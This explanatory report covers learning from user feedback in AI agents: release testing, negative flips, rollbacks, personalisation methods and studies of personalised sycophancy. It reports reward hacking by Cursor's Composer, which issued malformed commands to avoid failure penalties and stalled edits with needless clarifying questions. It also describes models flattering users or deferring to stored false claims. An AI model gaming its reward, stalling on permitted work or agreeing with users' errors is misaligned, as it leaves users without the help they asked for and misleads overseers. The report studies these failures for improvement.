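Cursor's original scoring encouraged Composer to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, trying earns −0.6 on average. Cursor discarded attempts with malformed commands, so these in effect earned 0, which was better than trying. Once Cursor counted them as failures, they earned −1 and trying was better again. Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor discovered the problem.

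The other reward hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor was monitoring how often Composer edited code, saw the rate falling steeply, and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

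Tab's reward is also zero when it shows no suggestion, which works well because programmers can keep typing without one. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after a needless question. A cooking assistant with Composer's original reward might keep asking about allergies and oven sizes to avoid giving a recipe that could get a one-star rating.

This second hack could have improved the main figure in Cursor's A/B test. In an invented example, four requests in ten are hard, and users keep 95% of Composer's edits on easy requests and 70% on hard ones, or 85% overall. If Composer avoids half of the hard requests by asking questions, the share rises to almost 89%, although Composer makes edits for a fifth fewer requests. A rise in the share of edits kept means little unless developers also report how many edits the agent made, and Jackson and colleagues don't report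 this for the A/B test.

They argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users want to get things done and will object. This is true of hacks that annoy users, but much less so of code that works today but has a security hole, or a recipe that produces tasty but undercooked chicken. Simulated training doesn't avoid reward hacking either. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports Cursor's warning that training on many more artificial tasks had made its later model more prone to it.

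### Newly broken tasks

Suppose an agent's success rate on 100 test tasks rises from 85% to 87%. The new version may have fixed six tasks and broken four:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 81 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 9 |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the four broken tasks negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all tasks, which is 4% here. Someone who uses the agent mainly for one of those four tasks will find the new version much worse.

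An update that improves a model slightly on average can still cause many negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) compared successive language models, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, and found more negative flips where the average improvement was smaller. These changes were much bigger than one of Cursor's five-hour updates, so the pattern may not hold there. Developers can train a new model to preserve its predecessor's correct answers. The *MUSCLE* method reduced negative flips this way while keeping most of the improvement. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies image recognition, warns that protecting what a model already knows can make it worse at learning new categories.

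In *AgentDevel*, Zhang (2026) tested a stricter rule for accepting updates. The system revised an agent's instructions and code, reran the agent on the same tasks, and counted how many tasks each revision fixed and broke. It accepted a revision that fixed 38 tasks and broke 4. It rejected a later one that fixed 42 and broke 28, despite the net gain of 14, because that revision broke 4% of the tasks that used to work.

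Zhang also ran the system without this rule on WebArena, a set of website tasks. The final agent succeeded on 35.0% of new test tasks, compared with 34.2% with the rule. But 14.8% of previously working tasks broke along the way, compared with 3.1%, and the system made four bad releases instead of none. The count of bad releases was almost certain to favour the rule, because Zhang defined a bad release as one that broke too many tasks.

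A bigger limitation is that Zhang counted broken tasks only in the set used to develop the agent. With the rule, the final agent succeeded on 78.5% of those tasks but only 34.2% of new ones. The rule protected tasks in the development set, but Zhang did not measure how many other tasks broke.

Chance can also make a task appear broken. If an agent succeeds at each task 90% of the time and developers run it twice without changing it, 9% of tasks will succeed the first time and fail the second. This is more than the four broken tasks in the example. Developers need to run each task several times before concluding that an update broke it.

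### Small losses over many steps

A slight drop in reliability matters more when a task has many steps. If an agent completes each of ten independent steps 95% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 93% per step, this falls to 48%. A drop of two percentage points that looks unimportant in a test of single steps therefore means the agent completes about one-fifth fewer tasks.

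Real steps are rarely independent. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz of Cursor, describes how this can help or hurt an agent. Cursor's agent often recovers from a failed tool call, such as an attempt to read a missing file, which helps it finish more tasks than the formula predicts. But the error also stays in the model's context, and several errors together can worsen its later decisions.

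Cursor has raised the reliability of every tool to at least 99%, and often to 99.9%. At 99%, about 61% of sessions with 50 tool calls would contain no tool error, compared with about 95% at 99.9%. Heule and Katz set off an alarm when errors rise well above the usual rate for a particular tool and model. An overall error rate could hide a serious fault in a tool that programmers use only occasionally.

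### Testing before release

The easiest protection is a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. Cursor's set, CursorBench, pairs requests from its own engineers with the code they eventually kept. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that the requests are short and often ambiguous, like those programmers really send. Such a set can catch a new version that fails at familiar work before any customer sees it. CursorBench misses failures at work that Cursor's engineers don't do, and answers that satisfy an automated grader but annoy users.

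Cursor updates CursorBench every few months because programmers' requests change. This keeps the tests relevant, but Jain warns against comparing scores from different editions. Developers can still compare versions of the agent by running an old version on the new tests as well.

Developers also need to compare each candidate with a version from weeks earlier. If each release breaks 0.2% of working tasks, a 500-task test will show only about one new failure per release, which is easy to miss. If nothing repairs these failures, 100 releases will break about 18% of the tasks. At one release every five hours, that takes about three weeks.

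Before testing, developers should set limits on safety and task success that a high average can't override. For the cooking assistant, one limit could be that every chicken recipe must give 165°F as the safe internal temperature. Such limits keep training from sacrificing safety for higher star ratings, but only for dangers that the developers have thought of and can detect. Rare dangers are especially hard to detect. A candidate that gives no dangerous advice in 1,000 test conversations could still give it in as many as about three of every 1,000 conversations.

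### From a few users to everyone

Next, developers can give the new version to a small random group and keep a comparison group on the old one. This catches problems that appear only with real users, and it separates the effect of the update from that of a holiday or a change in the audience. Heule and Katz check how much of the agent's code remains after fixed periods, and have a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction. For example, a programmer who moves on to the next feature is probably more satisfied than one who pastes in an error report. The comparison misses anything that happens after the test ends, so Cursor, on a five-hour cycle, can't wait to see whether programmers delete the code the following week.

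GitHub describes a slower routine in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*. Its model does much the same job as Tab, but the reward comes from a large language model rather than users' reactions. GitHub tests candidates on prepared cases, has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them, and then tries the best on a small share of real requests. Over one summer it tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the version released in May.

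The table shows GitHub's A/B results for each release against the version then in use. The last column is a calculation that assumes GitHub measures acceptance as a share of suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
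| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The November version would have given programmers slightly fewer suggestions they wanted, but interrupted them far less. This is probably better for most of them, though some told GitHub that they wanted more suggestions.

Gradual release limits the harm from a bad version but also makes the harm harder to detect. Suppose a cooking assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and a new version gives dangerous advice in two per 1,000. There will be about 200 dangerous conversations on the first day if everyone gets the new version, but only about two if 1% of users get it, and the developers could easily miss both. They should therefore check most carefully for dangerous advice in the first small group, and wait long enough to find it before releasing the version more widely.

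### When the tests pass and users complain

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its coding agent, in March and April 2026. All three passed Anthropic's checks but made the agent worse. Although the changes did not come from training on feedback, they are a useful test of release procedures.

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests showed only a slight loss of quality, but users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Most nevertheless kept the new default, so their behaviour alone would have suggested that they were content. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
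- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, which left the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the agent to write less. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

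Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, a problem it had also reported in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Two unrelated experiments then made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. Releasing in stages would have helped most if Anthropic had made one change at a time and withheld every change from one group of users.

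A broader test set would help only if it were large enough. For tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time, developers need about 2,800 attempts with each version to detect a drop of three percentage points reliably. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, but a few dozen tasks are still too few.

Anthropic has promised broader tests, gradual releases and "soak periods", in which only a limited group gets a change for a while before it is released more widely. A soak period could have caught the deletion bug, because it would have included users who left a conversation for an hour and came back. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

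### Going back to an older version

If a fault gets through, the developers need a working version to return to. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a release of an agent can include its instructions, tools, permissions and approval rules as well as the software that runs it. Developers have to save all of these, because restoring the old model weights will not fix a fault in any of them. The survey also cites a recommendation to decide in advance what would trigger a return to the old version. This is sensible, because developers who have just released an improvement may be reluctant to believe that it failed.

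Undoing a faulty update is harder when an agent learns continuously. Simon Willison reports that in August 2025, an update to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 degraded some of its answers for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic withdrew the update. An agent released every five hours would go through eleven more releases in that time, each trained on conversations with a faulty version. The developers would have to return to the last good version and discard the data collected since then, or the fault could come back through training.

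A rollback also cannot undo what the agent has already done. Programmers may have built on its faulty code, and a cook may have served guests chicken prepared on its bad advice.

### How often to change the agent

Fast updates are most valuable when developers know about a dangerous fault and how to fix it. If the cooking assistant starts giving the wrong temperature for chicken, its users should not have to wait for next month's version. Frequent releases also tend to contain fewer changes each, which makes it easier to find the one that caused a problem. But in Anthropic's case most of the delay came from noticing and tracing the faults, so a faster release cycle would not have shortened it much.

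The main drawback is that users can't rely on what they have learned about the agent. A programmer who has seen Composer handle database changes correctly for a month will check them less carefully. If an update then breaks this ability, it will do more harm than a failure at a task the programmer never trusted Composer with. An update that fixes six tasks and breaks four is therefore a net loss if breaking a task does more than 1.5 times as much harm as fixing one does good.

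Developers can release urgent repairs within hours and hold back learned changes until they have tested them on more users and for longer. A week's delay does little harm when the change only makes the cooking assistant friendlier. Developers can also let each conversation finish on the version it started with. Heule and Katz already advise users not to switch models during a conversation, because the new model has to continue another model's work. For people who build their work around an agent, a version that stays the same for a stated period may be more useful than one that gets slightly better on average every five hours.

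## Methods for adapting an agent to one person

An update to a shared model changes the agent for everyone, including people who were happy with it. To change only one person's conversations, developers can offer settings, put remembered facts into the prompt, keep a small set of numbers for each user, or train the model's weights on that user's messages. Methods later in this list can pick up habits that the user never stated, but they are harder to inspect and undo.

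| What changes | What the system stores | How feedback changes it | How a user can check or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | The options the user chose | Only the user changes them | Open the menu and switch back |
| Facts in the prompt | Past messages or a written summary | New messages join the record or alter the summary | Read, correct or delete the notes |
| Numbers for each user | From about 80 to about 32,000 numbers | Corrections or further training adjust them | Delete them, though few of them mean anything to a reader |
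| The model's weights | A personal copy of the model | Training adjusts the whole copy | Return to an earlier copy |

### One reaction in 50 days

Every method except settings needs feedback from the individual user, and there is very little of it. If a user reacts to one reply in 1,000, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, and receives 20 replies a day, the agent gets about seven reactions a year. Most will have nothing to do with the preference the developers want to learn.

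With so little evidence, it makes sense to start from what most users like and move away from it gradually. A standard way to do this is to estimate the user's preference as

(n·x + k·m) / (n + k).

Here *n* is the number of reactions from this user, *x* is the share of them that are favourable, and *m* is the favourable share among all users. The formula adds *k* imaginary reactions to the user's own, with the same favourable share as the whole population. Suppose 40% of users like long answers and *k* is 20. If someone has liked three long answers out of three, the estimate is (3 + 8)/23, or 0.48, so the agent still has no good reason to prefer long answers. Thirty likes out of thirty would raise the estimate to 0.76, but a user who reacts once every 50 days would take more than four years to give that many.

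The right value of *k* depends on how much people differ. If 40% of users always like long answers and the rest never do, a single reaction is nearly enough to tell which kind of user someone is, and *k* should be close to zero. If nearly everyone likes long answers 40% of the time, depending on the question, three likes are weak evidence about the person and *k* should be large. With *k* = 1, three likes out of three would already raise the estimate to 0.85. Developers can estimate *k* from users who react often, though those users may not be typical.

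A user can avoid most of this by saying what he wants, such as "keep it short".

### Settings and written notes

A settings menu lets the user state a preference once. The system stores the choice and adds a matching instruction to every prompt. The user can see and reverse the choice, and the system cannot change it by misreading a reaction.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a small model a written description of a simulated user's taste and trained another copy on that user's replies. The trained copy came to match the one with the description, and sometimes did better. This suggests that people who can describe what they want can get most of the benefit immediately, without training. Training is more useful for preferences that people can't describe, or that a model follows poorly when given a description.

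But a menu, like Amazon's touch-screen form, covers only what its developers thought to list, and "moister chicken" is unlikely to be there.

Written notes can hold anything that came up in conversation. The agent either looks up relevant past messages before it replies or reads a summary of the user written by another model. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, compared these approaches on LaMP, a benchmark that uses people's past reviews, film tags, headlines and other records. In one task, a model predicted a user's star rating of a product from the text of the review. Its average error was 0.42 stars when it saw one of the user's earlier reviews, 0.38 with two and 0.39 with four. A written summary of the user reduced the error to 0.30, but also showing the model an earlier review raised it to 0.36.

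Cao and colleagues conclude that such methods depend too much on how developers assemble the prompt. The review test had only 112 questions, so some of the differences between variants could be due to chance. On 3,302 questions about film tags, every variant got between 58.6% and 59.8% right, so the choice of variant hardly mattered.

Notes are the easiest kind of learned information for users to correct. They can change "dislikes temperature warnings" to "prefers short temperature warnings", and the next reply will reflect the change. Deleting a message is less reliable if the agent still uses a summary written from it, so developers need to rewrite the summary as well.

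### Corrections stored outside the model

Software can also store a user's corrections as numbers and keep the language model frozen, meaning that its weights never change. *Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that picks from a list of options. The user either accepts the agent's choice or names a better one. For each user, the system keeps a count of how often they have chosen each option, two lists of 32 numbers that record the direction of past corrections, and two numbers that set how much to rely on each list. In the main test, this data takes up at most 324 bytes per user.

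The frozen model gives each option a score and a list of 32 numbers, *r*, that describes it. Leaving out some scaling, the system then calculates

new score = model's score + bonus for past choices + μ·r,

where μ is one of the user's two stored lists. When the user replaces option A with option B, the list changes to

μ + τ(r_B − r_A).

The step τ is just large enough for B to beat A by a set margin next time, up to a cap. If B already leads by that margin, the list doesn't change. Options that resemble B also gain, so a cook who replaces roast chicken breast with braised thighs would probably see stewed thighs move up too. The second list works the same way but without the bonus, and the system relies more on whichever list has recently made fewer mistakes for that user.

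The bonus depends on a version of the blending formula. With 15 options, it uses

(times the user chose this option + 0.5) / (all the user's choices + 7.5).

This is the same as setting *k* to 7.5 and *m* to 1/15, so a new user starts with no favourite. If the user's first three choices are all the same option, its value rises from 0.07 to 0.33.

Feng and colleagues tested the system by replaying 711 recorded film-tag choices from 92 people, revealing each person's real choice only after the system had made its own. The figures are averages over users.

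| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 39.44% |
| Last four interactions added to the prompt | 42.40% |
| Simple counts of past choices | 43.74% |
| Jev-DLC | 44.83% |

Jev-DLC beat the method that adds four past interactions to the prompt by 2.43 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.33 to 6.30, so the two may be equally accurate. Jev-DLC also needs less computation, because the longer prompts added about 260 tokens to each request and raised the model's processing time from 301 to 450 milliseconds. Simple counts achieved about 80% of Jev-DLC's gain over the frozen model, so a developer should probably try counting first, at least where people keep choosing from the same few options. On news articles, where the options keep changing, Jev-DLC reached 29.7%, compared with 31.3% for a method that averages each user's past choices.

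The design has two advantages that accuracy figures don't measure. Resetting the user's numbers restores the original model's choices exactly, because nothing else has changed. A fixed rule also removes forbidden options before the system adds the personal scores, so no amount of feedback can bring them back. A cooking assistant built this way could never pick 140°F for chicken if its developers had forbidden that option. Feng and colleagues did not test the method on freely written replies.

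The numbers stored for each user only make sense with the version of the shared model that produced them, so Jev-DLC requires a reset or a deliberate conversion when the model changes. An agent whose shared model is updated every five hours would have to convert every user's numbers several times a day or repeatedly lose what it had learned about each user.

### TAP-PER's 32,000 numbers

In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao and colleagues propose TAP-PER, a system that can personalise free text as well as choices from a list. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers before processing it. TAP-PER puts eight extra lists of 4,096 numbers each in front of the user's request. These 32,768 numbers are the user's prefix. They affect the reply much as an instruction would, but they don't correspond to any words.

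Training adjusts the prefix so that the model better predicts what this user wrote or chose. TAP-PER combines this prefix with a second one, which a shared network computes for each request from the user's past records. The network gives more weight to records relevant to the request and less to older ones. All users also share an add-on to the model that helps it use the prefixes.

TAP-PER got 75.1% of film tags right, compared with 59.5% for the same model without personalisation. An earlier method that trains a separate add-on of about 4.2 million parameters for each user got 67.9%. TAP-PER uses about 1/130 as many parameters per user, though its shared parts contain another 205 million. These results come from the benchmark's most active users, who had an average of 56 past film tags each, far more data than most people would give a cooking assistant.

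#### Updating the prefix alone

To simulate learning during use, Cao and colleagues trained TAP-PER on the first half of each user's history and then supplied the rest in five batches. They compared four ways of handling the new data:

- leaving everything unchanged
- updating only the user's prefix
- updating the prefix and the shared parts
- retraining TAP-PER from scratch on all the data so far.

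Updating both the prefix and the shared parts ended within about one point of full retraining on both tasks. Updating only the prefix worked steadily for research paper titles but brought smaller gains for film tags. The title writers averaged 443 past records, or about 44 per batch, while the film taggers had only five or six per batch.

The best lightweight method therefore changed parts of the model that all users share, so developers who use it need to run the same release tests as for any other shared update. Updating only the prefix can't affect other users, but it needs a lot of data from one person. Cao and colleagues found that updates from one or two examples can be unstable, and recommend waiting until a user has supplied enough reliable examples. Until then, the shared network can work from whatever records exist. It predicted 62.7% of film tags correctly for users it had never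 trained on, compared with 60.7% without personalisation.

Each of these records also contained the right answer, such as the tag the user had chosen. A thumbs-up contains much less information, so the experiment probably makes learning from ordinary reactions look easier than it is. When Cao and colleagues randomly corrupted 30% of the new records, the score for titles fell only from 0.476 to 0.468. But random errors partly cancel out, so this result doesn't show what would happen with a user who makes the same error consistently, such as always rewarding undercooked chicken.

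Cao and colleagues say users should be able to inspect, update or delete what the system has learned about them. Inspection is difficult because nobody can read a preference from the prefix's 32,768 numbers. A developer could instead show the user how the agent answers a few standard questions with and without the prefix. The prefix is easy to delete, but deleting it leaves the stored records, which could continue to influence replies. At 500 records per user, these take up about 4 megabytes, around 60 times as much as the prefix at the same precision.

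### Filling in missing feedback

TAP-PER does not address what to do with conversations that receive no reaction. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, have the model predict the missing score and train on the prediction. COPE stores ten lists of numbers for each user, about 20,000 numbers in total, and places them in front of the prompt as TAP-PER does. After each round of conversations, one update does three things:

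1. It adjusts the user's numbers so that the model can better predict the user's written comment on a reply.
2. It trains the model to predict the user's score, with a reward for an exact match and a partial reward for coming close.
3. It trains the model to write better replies, using the real score where there is one and the predicted score elsewhere.

In the third step, a separate model judges whether the reply is complete. A reply that fails this test gets no reward, just as failing one test leaves the Alibaba assistant with no reward because its grades are multiplied together.

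A language model played the users, based on 256 profiles from a public benchmark. Each user had 51 single-reply conversations during training, on subjects that interested them, followed by new test tasks involving preferences that had already come up. The scores below are out of 10 and combine fit to the user's preferences with completeness.

| Method | Feedback on 25% of replies | Feedback on 50% | Feedback on 75% |
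|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE and six retrieved interactions | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

COPE's score fell by only 0.16 points when the share of replies receiving feedback dropped from 75% to 25%. The predictions evidently helped, because a version without the first two steps scored only 3.36 with feedback on half of the replies. Adding retrieved interactions raised the score further, so developers can use stored numbers and written notes together. The best version still met only about half of what the simulated users wanted.

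Feedback on one reply in four is much more than a public chatbot typically gets. At that rate, each simulated user gave about 13 written comments with scores. At one reaction per 1,000 replies, all 256 users together would have given about 13 reactions, and each user would have had a 5% chance of reacting at all. COPE needs real feedback to make its predictions, and the experiment does not show whether they would work with so little of it.

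The predictions were also only moderately accurate. Cao and colleagues looked at 423 pairs of replies that a simulated user had scored differently. The model ranked 49% of the pairs correctly and 18% incorrectly, and gave both replies the same score in the other 33%. The published accuracy of 73% leaves out those ties. If the model wrongly learns that a user likes flattery, it will reward itself for flattery in every conversation without feedback, and a user who rarely reacts will seldom correct it.

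The same language model simulated the users during training and graded the final replies, so COPE may partly have learned to produce replies that this model rates highly. Two checks reduce this concern. COPE still scored highest with a different model as user and grader, at 4.23 compared with 2.16 for no personalisation. A human annotator also preferred COPE to its closest competitor in 120 of 204 comparisons, with 48 ties, but had to guess what each user would like from their profile alone.

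When a user leaves a service that runs COPE, the service can delete the 20,000 numbers specific to him, but it can't remove everything it learned from him, because each update also changes the weights that all users share. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions did not clearly drop after the 51 rounds, but such tests would not reveal whether one group's tastes had affected replies to everyone else.

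### How a follow-up message changes the weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues go furthest, by training all the model's weights on what the user says next. They need no rating or reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a model often sees how to improve a reply once it has read the user's answer to it. It has five steps:

1. The model writes a reply, *y*, to the conversation so far, *x*.
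2. The user sends a follow-up message, *o*.
3. The software adds the follow-up to the original prompt, with an instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide.
4. The model does not write a new reply. It calculates how likely each token of its original reply would have been if it had known about the follow-up.
5. Training makes tokens more likely if the follow-up raised their probability, and less likely if it lowered it.

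The size and direction of the change for token *i* depend on

A_i = log [P(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(y_i | x, earlier tokens)].

If a word had a probability of 0.5 before the follow-up and 0.05 after it, A is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that he wanted only one word. Training then makes the "yes" more likely and the rest of the reply less likely. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would have barely moved and training would have had almost no effect.

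Distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. This method is self-distillation because the teacher is the same model with the follow-up in its prompt.

#### One user, a changed mind and three preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues used real conversations from WildChat to improve a model for users in general, but simulated users to study personalisation. In the first personalisation experiment, a language model played someone who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and responded to each summary in character. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. Training used batches of 16 exchanges, so the model had changed only about three times by the fiftieth exchange.

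In the second experiment, the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 exchanges, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon reversed what it had learned. This helps users whose tastes change, but a few dozen unusual messages, perhaps from a friend borrowing the account, could also undo a preference the user still holds.

The third experiment trained a larger model over 1,500 exchanges and introduced a new preference every 500. The preferences were for fewer emojis, less filler praise, and plain, direct answers without heavy formatting. The model learned each one without losing the earlier ones. These preferences were easy to combine, though, since a plain answer can also omit emojis and praise. The experiment doesn't show whether the model can learn preferences that depend on the topic, such as short answers about recipes and long ones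 about health.

The simulated users also made learning easier than real ones would. They responded to every reply, kept to their assigned preferences, and were told to comment on nothing else. A real person who received 20 replies a day would need 75 days to reach 1,500 exchanges, and many of their messages would have nothing to do with style. They would still supply far more material than someone who only presses feedback buttons, because this method can use ordinary follow-up messages.

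A more serious gap is that the judge was told to ignore factual correctness, so a short summary could win even if it left out the main point or got it wrong. The high win rates show that the model learned a style, but they don't measure whether its summaries stayed accurate.

#### Undoing what the weights have learned

A personal copy of the 4-billion-weight model from the first experiment would need about 8 gigabytes at normal precision. A company could afford this for a few important customers but not for hundreds of millions of users. Small personal add-ons would cost much less, but Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test their method with add-ons.

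A user can't find an unwanted change by inspecting the model's weights. Developers could keep a log of each follow-up message and the words it made more or less likely, which Kleine Buening and colleagues display as coloured text. A cook who had complained about nagging could then see that his complaint had made the word "thermometer" less likely. To undo that change, the developers would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the complaint and train it again without that message. Training the model in the opposite direction may restore the old behaviour, but it may also leave side effects.

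### What should stay the same

The self-distillation experiments covered only style preferences, and style can safely vary between users as long as facts and safety steps stay the same. The blending formula is therefore a sensible way to estimate whether someone likes long answers, but it is unsuitable for factual or safety decisions such as choosing a cooking temperature.

Facts about the user are different from preferences, and they should often change the answer. A cook with a nut allergy needs a different recipe, and one with a weak oven needs a longer cooking time. The agent can act on these facts because they change what is correct or safe for the user, whether or not the user likes the result.

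A complaint can involve both style and safety. If the man with the dry chicken says "stop going on about the thermometer", self-distillation trains the model to respond as it would have with that message in its prompt. That response might shorten the reminder to "165°F in the thickest part", which keeps the temperature, or drop the reminder entirely, in which case the model learns to leave it out of later recipes too. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate harmless feedback from harmful feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the follow-up, but did not test this.

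Developers can make the separation more reliable by keeping safety steps out of the personalised part, so that a user's settings or stored numbers affect only the wording around the temperature. COPE's test for completeness could help enforce this if the temperature counted as a key point. Developers can't examine every user's version by hand, but they can put the same safety questions to a sample of versions, including those furthest from the default.

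## What personalisation does to consistency, accuracy and users' judgement

A personalised agent should adapt to a user's tastes and needs without changing the facts. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that many language models are more likely to agree with a user's mistakes once they have a description of that user.

### Three forms of inconsistency

A personalised assistant may give two users different facts. It is wrong to tell one cook to heat chicken to 165°F and another to 150°F because he likes it juicy, though leaving peanuts out of a recipe for a user with an allergy is appropriate.

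An agent's answers to the same user may change over time. They should change if he has bought a new oven or the official advice has changed, and updates to the shared model can also change them, with or without personalisation. It is a fault if they change only because the agent has stored a mistaken claim of his. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests for this with 1,600 tasks in which an agent can save a user's claim and rely on it in a later chat, without seeing the original conversation. Agents failed 35.6% of the time without a saved claim, and having one raised the failure rate by about twenty percentage points even when the later questions were about a different subject. In a trial with one model, fixing the saved claim worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) counts it as an error to rely on memory when a task calls for factual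 evidence or newer information, which is a sensible rule for most stored beliefs.

Several people may also share a device. Suppose the man with the dry chicken shares a kitchen speaker, and its one profile, with his family. He likes five-word answers, but his daughter is learning to cook and needs full explanations. An agent that averages their reactions will suit neither of them, and one that follows whoever reacts more often will give the daughter five-word answers if her father reacts more. Some rules should apply to the whole household, such as keeping peanuts out of every recipe because one person is allergic. The agent could store those rules for the household and everything else for each person, and use the default style when it can't tell who is speaking.

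Models can also confuse the user with other people, even when only one person is using them. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models facts about a user and then asked about other things. When a request was about someone else in a similar position, the models wrongly applied the user's details in 45% of cases on average. The researchers had searched for requests that caused failures and counted a request as failed if any of three replies was faulty, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

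### Profiles and agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement with a user as a failure only when the user's claim needed correcting or qualifying, since agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models. In some conditions the model first received a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both.

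| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then unrelated science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| A personal conversation but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| Unrelated science and coding questions | −1.45 |

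When given nothing to read beforehand, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, and the user's profile raised that rate by roughly a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, for example, and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was about the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

Someone else's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the problem. The user's own profile contained views and circumstances that the message touched on. Its effect weakened when 32,000 tokens separated it from the message, perhaps because models give less weight to text further back. The test messages were aimed at the person in the profile, whereas most requests to a cooking assistant have nothing to do with the cook's identity or opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test,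 not an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 American students, who took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks and sent 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. For some replies, the models were given a student's full conversation history, and for others, a short memory profile that a model had distilled from it. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person in the conflict seeking advice had done anything wrong.

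| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

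For three of the models, a short profile did more harm than the whole history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction may have mattered more than the profile's contents. GPT 5.1 received the same instruction and was unaffected, so a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

Jain and colleagues also found that unrelated conversations made three models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, whereas unrelated questions made models slightly less agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. Jain and colleagues used chats about general facts and writing tasks, which may have set a more accommodating tone than the mathematics and coding problems Bhattacharjee and colleagues used. The teams also tested different models on different kinds of request, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Whatever the reason, developers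 can't predict the effect of a long history from its length.

### What gets lost in the notes

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three products that give a model short notes on past conversations instead of the conversations themselves. They simulated earlier chats in which a user had expressed a misconception, then asked the model a multiple-choice question that someone with that misconception would get wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 answered correctly.

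| What GPT-5.2 saw | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| The full earlier chat | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |

On moral questions, Mem0 supplied only slightly more than one note on average, but this lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to nearly the 50% expected from guessing, even though most people agree on the answers. Its accuracy on scientific questions barely changed. The difference may be because GPT-5.2 can check a scientific claim against what it learned in training, but treats a note about a user's moral beliefs as a sign of how that user wants the question answered.

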